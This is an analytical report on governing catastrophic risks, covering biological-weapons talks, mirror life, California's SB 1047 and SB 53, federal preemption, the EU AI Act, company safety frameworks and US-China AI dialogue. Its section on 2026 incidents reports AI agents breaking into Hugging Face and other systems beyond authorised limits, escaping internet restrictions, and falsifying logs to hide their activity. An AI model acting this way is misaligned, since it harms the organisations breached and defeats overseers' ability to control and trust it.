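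Delegates made more progress in August 2026, and by the end of that session had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure is a poor guide to the chance of success, because the agreed paragraphs lapse if the whole report fails and the unsettled ones include some of the hardest. Controls on transfers of materials and technology, which divided the protocol negotiators 25 years ago, are still deeply contested, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

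The United States, like Russia and Iran, is an obstacle. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie describes American objections to the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, to donations from non-parties such as the EU, and to a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists. In 2001 a different decision in Washington would at least have kept the talks going, but now several governments with different reasons would have to give way at the same time.

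The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all the parties in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic in August but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. In his CBW Events report on the session, Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and contains no promise of technical exchange for states to dispute.

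Success would at first bring only the two mechanisms and further talks on compliance for 20 working days a year. CBW Events expects substantive negotiations only after another conference about five years later. These first steps would cost an estimated two to three times the present budget, or roughly $4 million to $6 million a year. Diplomats would still have to persuade finance ministries that normally allow no growth in spending on international bodies.

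### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can be left-handed or right-handed, and living things on Earth use the same versions. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of humans, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Natural predators might also fail to control it. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and they called for a halt to work aimed at creating one unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

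The warning was taken seriously partly because some of those who gave it had wanted to build such an organism. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and abandoned the project. In the nanotechnology dispute, by contrast, most of the scientists whose funding was at stake insisted that the feared machine was impossible. Scientists met to discuss mirror life in 2025, first at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and then in Manchester. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary moratorium, but neither the meetings nor the recommendation created binding rules.

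Restraint has been easy so far because no company sells mirror organisms, no army is known to want them, and a researcher who gives up trying to make them can use her skills on something else. The situation resembles that of 1974, except that biologists now have far more sources of funding and work in more countries. The predicted danger is also untested, since nobody can study how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one.

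Companies have more interest in mirror molecules than in mirror organisms. Drugs made from mirror molecules could last longer in the body because natural enzymes can't easily break them down. Most of the scientists who fear mirror life want research on these molecules to continue, but they disagree about where it should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in cells, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main barriers to making a mirror cell. Few people would lose much from a rule against building a mirror ribosome today, but the rule will become harder to adopt once a company has invested in the technology.

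## Artificial intelligence: attempts at national and regional law

Legislators who took up the catastrophic risks of AI in 2024 faced companies already spending billions of dollars on frontier models, whereas anyone drafting a rule on mirror life faces no comparable industry. California's first bill, SB 1047, passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law after losing most of the provisions that companies disliked. At the federal level, the main dispute has been whether Congress should stop states from passing such laws.

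### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as models adapted from these through further training that cost over $10 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparable. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly independent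 compliance audits from 2026, and reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

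Senator Wiener softened the bill that August. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in accident law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, because models can behave in unexpected ways.

The coalitions did not follow party lines. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, criticised it as a threat to innovation. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) lists OpenAI among its many opponents in Silicon Valley. Both houses still passed the bill by roughly three to one.

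### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill regulated models according to their size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

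The objection about size is weak, because it is a reason to add rules for small models, not to drop the rules for large ones. The objection about evidence is better, because in 2024 companies had little experience of preventing catastrophic harm from AI, and a court would have had few established practices for deciding what reasonable care required. According to Legal Dive, Senator Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", given the paralysis in Congress.

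Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53.

### What SB 53 gave up

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the new law, which requires far less than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
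| Before training | Security, a means of shutdown and a safety protocol | No duties |
| Before release | Tests, and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | A public report, which for large developers includes their risk assessments |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | No audit, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
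| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the relevant risks |
| New regulator | A nine-member board | None |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company promised to let outsiders test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons and then skipped a test, the state could fine it up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.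 The company would probably break no rule if it withdrew the promise before skipping the test and explained why.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 covered the theft or escape of a model, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore have no duty to report cases like those of summer 2026, when AI models broke into real computer systems without injuring anyone.

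Legislators deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from California's SB 53 shortly before the final vote, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes intense lobbying by large AI companies and last-minute amendments that weakened the sponsors' original proposals. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the state senator who wrote the bill advertised that it imposed no liability for the harm a model causes.

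These concessions helped win over part of the industry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 but said it would have preferred a federal law, according to *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*. Several leading developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety policies, and Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn those promises into law. In line with the predictions of the economic models, the bill therefore cost careful companies little and held their rivals to similar standards, as a DNA-screening law would for suppliers that already screen.

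Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the Act as "transparency and incident reporting without substantive safety mandates". That is accurate, but companies can be fined for breaking the promises in their published frameworks, which makes those promises stronger than voluntary ones. Transformer adds that the frameworks could help judges in later lawsuits decide what counts as reasonable care.

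SB 53 does not meet the objections Newsom gave for his veto. It still selects models by computing power, regardless of how people use them. The legislature conceded in the text that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom may have thought these flaws mattered less in a law that mainly gathers information. The audits, penalties and restrictions on release in the vetoed bill probably also influenced his decision more than his message suggested.

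### New York and other states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, a stricter bill than California's SB 53. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the two. The New York bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and it takes effect in January 2027.

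Other states have both adopted AI regulation and retreated from it. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law, mostly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, while xAI (Musk's AI company) and the federal Justice Department were challenging the law in court, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The same month, a trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports but plans to reintroduce it.

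### The opponents' case

Opponents of these laws argue that the danger is too uncertain to justify firm rules. An analysis of SB 53 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning about the risks of acting too early or too late. SB 53 partly addresses the objection by mainly requiring companies to provide information, but it defines incidents so narrowly that the state will miss some of the evidence it needs.

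Another worry, about the cost to small developers, was largely mistaken even in 2024. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defence of the bill, thezvi pointed out that, apart from some protection for whistleblowers, the bill placed no duties on a developer that spent less than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one. SB 53 goes further by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

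The objection about open models was stronger. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy and alter it. A developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so SB 1047 required shutdown only of copies the developer controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that versions altered by other people would not cause critical harm, unless the person altering the model had spent enough on the alteration to count as the developer under the bill. A company that could not predict what others would do with its model might have decided not to publish the weights. SB 53 removed this problem by dropping the duty, although an altered copy may be just as dangerous as before.

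Opponents also fear that regulation will let China overtake the United States. The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule slows developers. Writing a transparency report might take a few employees several weeks, while a ban on releasing a risky model could delay it for months. If the United States is only months ahead, such a ban could end its lead. SB 53 avoids the problem because it hardly delays anyone. The objection still applies to stricter rules, and neither a state nor Congress can remove it alone, because neither can regulate what Chinese laboratories build in China.

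The last major complaint is that companies would face conflicting state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example from online safety. Some laws require a website to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it may collect or keep to do so. Such conflicts can be expensive, especially for small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

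But few of those laws concern catastrophic risk. The California and New York rules are very similar, and a company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours would normally also meet California's 15-day deadline. California's SB 53 also blocks new local rules on the subject and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. The objection that state laws form a patchwork is therefore stronger against many other AI laws than against these two.

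### The attempt to block state laws

Congress could replace the patchwork of state laws with a single national law, because federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Much of the industry wants this. If Congress blocks state laws and puts little in their place, companies will face few rules at either level.

The first major attempt to block state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in a large 2025 budget bill, offered almost nothing in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

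President Trump then tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws.

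An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power it claims, and by late November 2026 no court had ruled on the question. But a state that expects to be sued and to lose a grant may weaken its law in advance, and Colorado rewrote its law before any judge had considered it.

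In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that these would have included audits of the leading developers twice a year. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft within days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, also opposes the three-year limit, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

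Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power is stronger than any in SB 53, and stronger in one respect than those in SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to go to court.

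### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future wants light national regulation in place of state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which examined federal election records, found that Public First's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

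NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that at least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. These figures don't show that the industry's money was more effective, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won without it.

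The most closely watched contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and its only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from the network.

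Both networks largely avoided contested races after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises a study of federal election records by The Intercept, an investigative news site. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The Intercept attributes this to public hostility towards AI and data centres. Another reason is that money has more effect in a primary, where few people vote and many have never heard of the candidates.

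Spending records can't show which bills legislators chose not to introduce for fear of being targeted as Bores was. They also reveal little about what donors get from a winning candidate they supported. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Companies lobbied over SB 53 and legislators removed the clauses the companies disliked, which is consistent with capture but also with ordinary compromise between a legislature and a governor who had already vetoed one bill. AI companies now fund both sides of the debate over regulation, and a company that favours regulation may hope to burden its rivals. SB 53 offers little support for that suspicion, because its heaviest duties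 fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic.

### The new Congress

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. State Senator Wiener won a House seat. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, which suggests that voters care far more about the subject than they did when SB 1047 failed.

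On 19 November Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a "floor", which would preempt weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would protect California's law, but companies would not get the single set of rules they have asked for, which is their main reason to support the bill.

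Several ideas from SB 1047 have also returned in federal bills. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

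None of these bills can pass with Democratic votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member voted, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Losing Obernolte's vote could also make it harder to recruit the other Republicans.

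The coalition for regulation is also broad but divided. Some members care most about electricity bills, others about jobs, children or human extinction. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that AI policy suffers when people worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones treat each other as competitors. They recommended an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. Incident reporting suits this approach, because a report of an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers is useful both to people worried about patients and to those worried about loss of control. A limit on data centres suits it less well. It might slow AI development slightly, but it would not make any model safer, and Congress could spend months on it.

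### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, entered into force on 1 August 2024, before any American state had regulated frontier AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for these models after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers.

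The compromise reached that December kept the binding duties but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront human extinction. The Act has no rule specifically on extinction, but its preamble mentions loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks that developers of these models should consider.

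Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It is still uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers against an American company and risk a trade dispute.

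In July 2026 an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. European companies had asked for a pause, and the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late. One of the delayed rules requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system safely. The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which three governments had tried to keep out of the Act, took effect on schedule.

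## Artificial intelligence: company commitments and agreements between states

California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large AI developer for breaking its published safety rules, but the developer writes those rules. Much therefore depends on what AI companies and governments do voluntarily. After AI models broke into real computer systems in 2026, several companies suspended some of their work, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

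### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train further or to release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

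The company starts by listing model abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold and decides in advance what safeguards a model above that threshold needs. It then tests its models as they develop. Suppose it gives 100 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half of them can use the model and half can use only a search engine. If 5 succeed with the search engine and 30 with the model, the company would probably treat the threshold as crossed. It would then need filters that block dangerous questions and security good enough to stop a thief from copying the model. If only 8 succeed with the model, the difference could be chance, and someone at the company has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

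The company makes that judgement about its own product. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, since the threshold is high, but outsiders could not easily check them.

A company can also release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Anthropic was more cautious with an earlier model, Mythos. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work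 with China to promote AI governance* notes that the company withheld it from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

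The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against thieves backed by a foreign state, were too hard for one company to achieve alone. It replaced the pledge with promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving its safety work.

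The argument is reasonable for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but any company can believe that about itself. The clause binds only a company with a significant lead, and each company judges for itself whether it has one. If three developers are roughly level and all adopt the clause, none of them has to pause.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health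 data portal. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

The officials in Nathan and Hyams's study had expected reform only after a disaster. These incidents were closer to warnings, since nobody is known to have been hurt. They are a test of the more hopeful belief that small harms can lead to reform before a large one happens.

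The companies reacted within weeks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused a late stage of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which they could operate software tools. In its report, the company attributed the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its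 authorised limits in internal tests.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, the only one of these steps it could take alone. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

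On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

| Company | What it did | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training in August and again in September; shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | To resume only with additional safeguards; to admit outside evaluators; to follow the White House accord |
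| Anthropic | Stopped outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | To admit outside evaluators; to follow the White House accord |
| Meta | Delayed a model | To follow the White House accord |

The companies made real sacrifices in taking these actions, but each chose when to stop and when to start again. Most of the promises concern outside scrutiny, which would matter more in the long run because outsiders could check whether a company had good reasons for stopping or starting again. The value of these promises depends on details that the companies control, such as whether an evaluator may publish an unwelcome finding.

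The incidents also prolonged the debate within the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid this. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligent AI. By then, small harms had changed what companies did and what politicians proposed, but had not led to a binding federal law.

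### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments had tried to agree on frontier AI well before these incidents. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed that the most advanced models could pose substantial risks through misuse or loss of control. They also agreed that countries would deal with these risks best by cooperating, but they did not limit anyone's research.

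Countries were less united at later summits. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did too little on national security. A stronger text might therefore have satisfied Britain, but not the United States.

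The United States, China and more than 80 other governments and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was easier to endorse because it relied on voluntary initiatives. An American official said at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

Disagreement about whether AI is dangerous does not fully explain these weak results. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and leading experts in the United States and China. Senior people in both countries had warned of AI escaping human control and of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A Chinese standards body had told companies to watch for models able to deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin deliberately looked for statements that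 acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people hold these views but not how common the views are.

The statements also show that China and the United States mean somewhat different things by safety. The same Chinese standards treat content that "violates core Socialist values" as a security risk. The two governments also preferred different forums. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported a new institution within the United Nations and equal access to the technology, whereas an American bill proposed common standards among "like-minded" countries. China was not a member of the network of AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2024. American and Chinese officials would probably find it easier to agree on testing whether a model helps to make a virus than on a general definition of safe AI.

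### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to help keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The agreement came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it cannot be a response to it.

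The dialogue's first meeting took place in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue at their Washington summit later that month and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced that the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

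The two governments described even this modest result differently. Trump calls AI "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said it respected the American wording.

A working incident channel needs shared rules on what to report as well as a telephone line. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Washington would have to convince Beijing quickly that this was not an attack. It could do so only if it knew about the accident. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says that each country would first need a domestic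 system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying the other country.

The United States does not yet have a national system of this kind. California's law does not generally require a company to report a loss of control that injures nobody, so an official with access to the channel might never learn of an accidental intrusion into a foreign network. Congress could remove this obstacle without China's help.

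In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese report gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether that round took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions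 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. China's official news agency spoke more generally of making sure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Chinese official could accept this wording without accepting any rule about weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

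Those details determine whether the understanding restrains anything. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is involved in the decision, but may do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

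Trump's position was unclear. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American research organisation, considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

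### Do the rivals behave as the race model predicts?

In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader whose rivals' abilities are public takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's revised policy follows almost the same rule, since the company will consider a pause only if it is well ahead. Chan similarly thinks Trump is more willing to approve talks with China because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the problem on the other side is that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

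American chip policy is also consistent with a race with China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so chip restrictions can raise safety by increasing the lead or lower it by increasing enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If restrictions increase the lead to 0.3 and enmity doesn't change, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also raise enmity to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, though China did threaten countermeasures that week.

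The pauses of August and September fit the race model less well. A team in that model has no reason to slow down after an accident, because it already knows the risks and the only prize comes at the end. OpenAI, by contrast, learned something new about its own agents. It also sells products continuously, so an accident can drive away customers and employees and lead to lawsuits long before anyone wins a race. An AI system that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so a company has a commercial reason to hold it back.

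These pauses also required fairly little sacrifice. The one announced in August lasted two weeks, and a developer three months ahead can stop for that long without losing its lead. If a leading company stopped for six months while a competitor released something better, that would be much stronger evidence against the model, but nobody has yet seen this happen.

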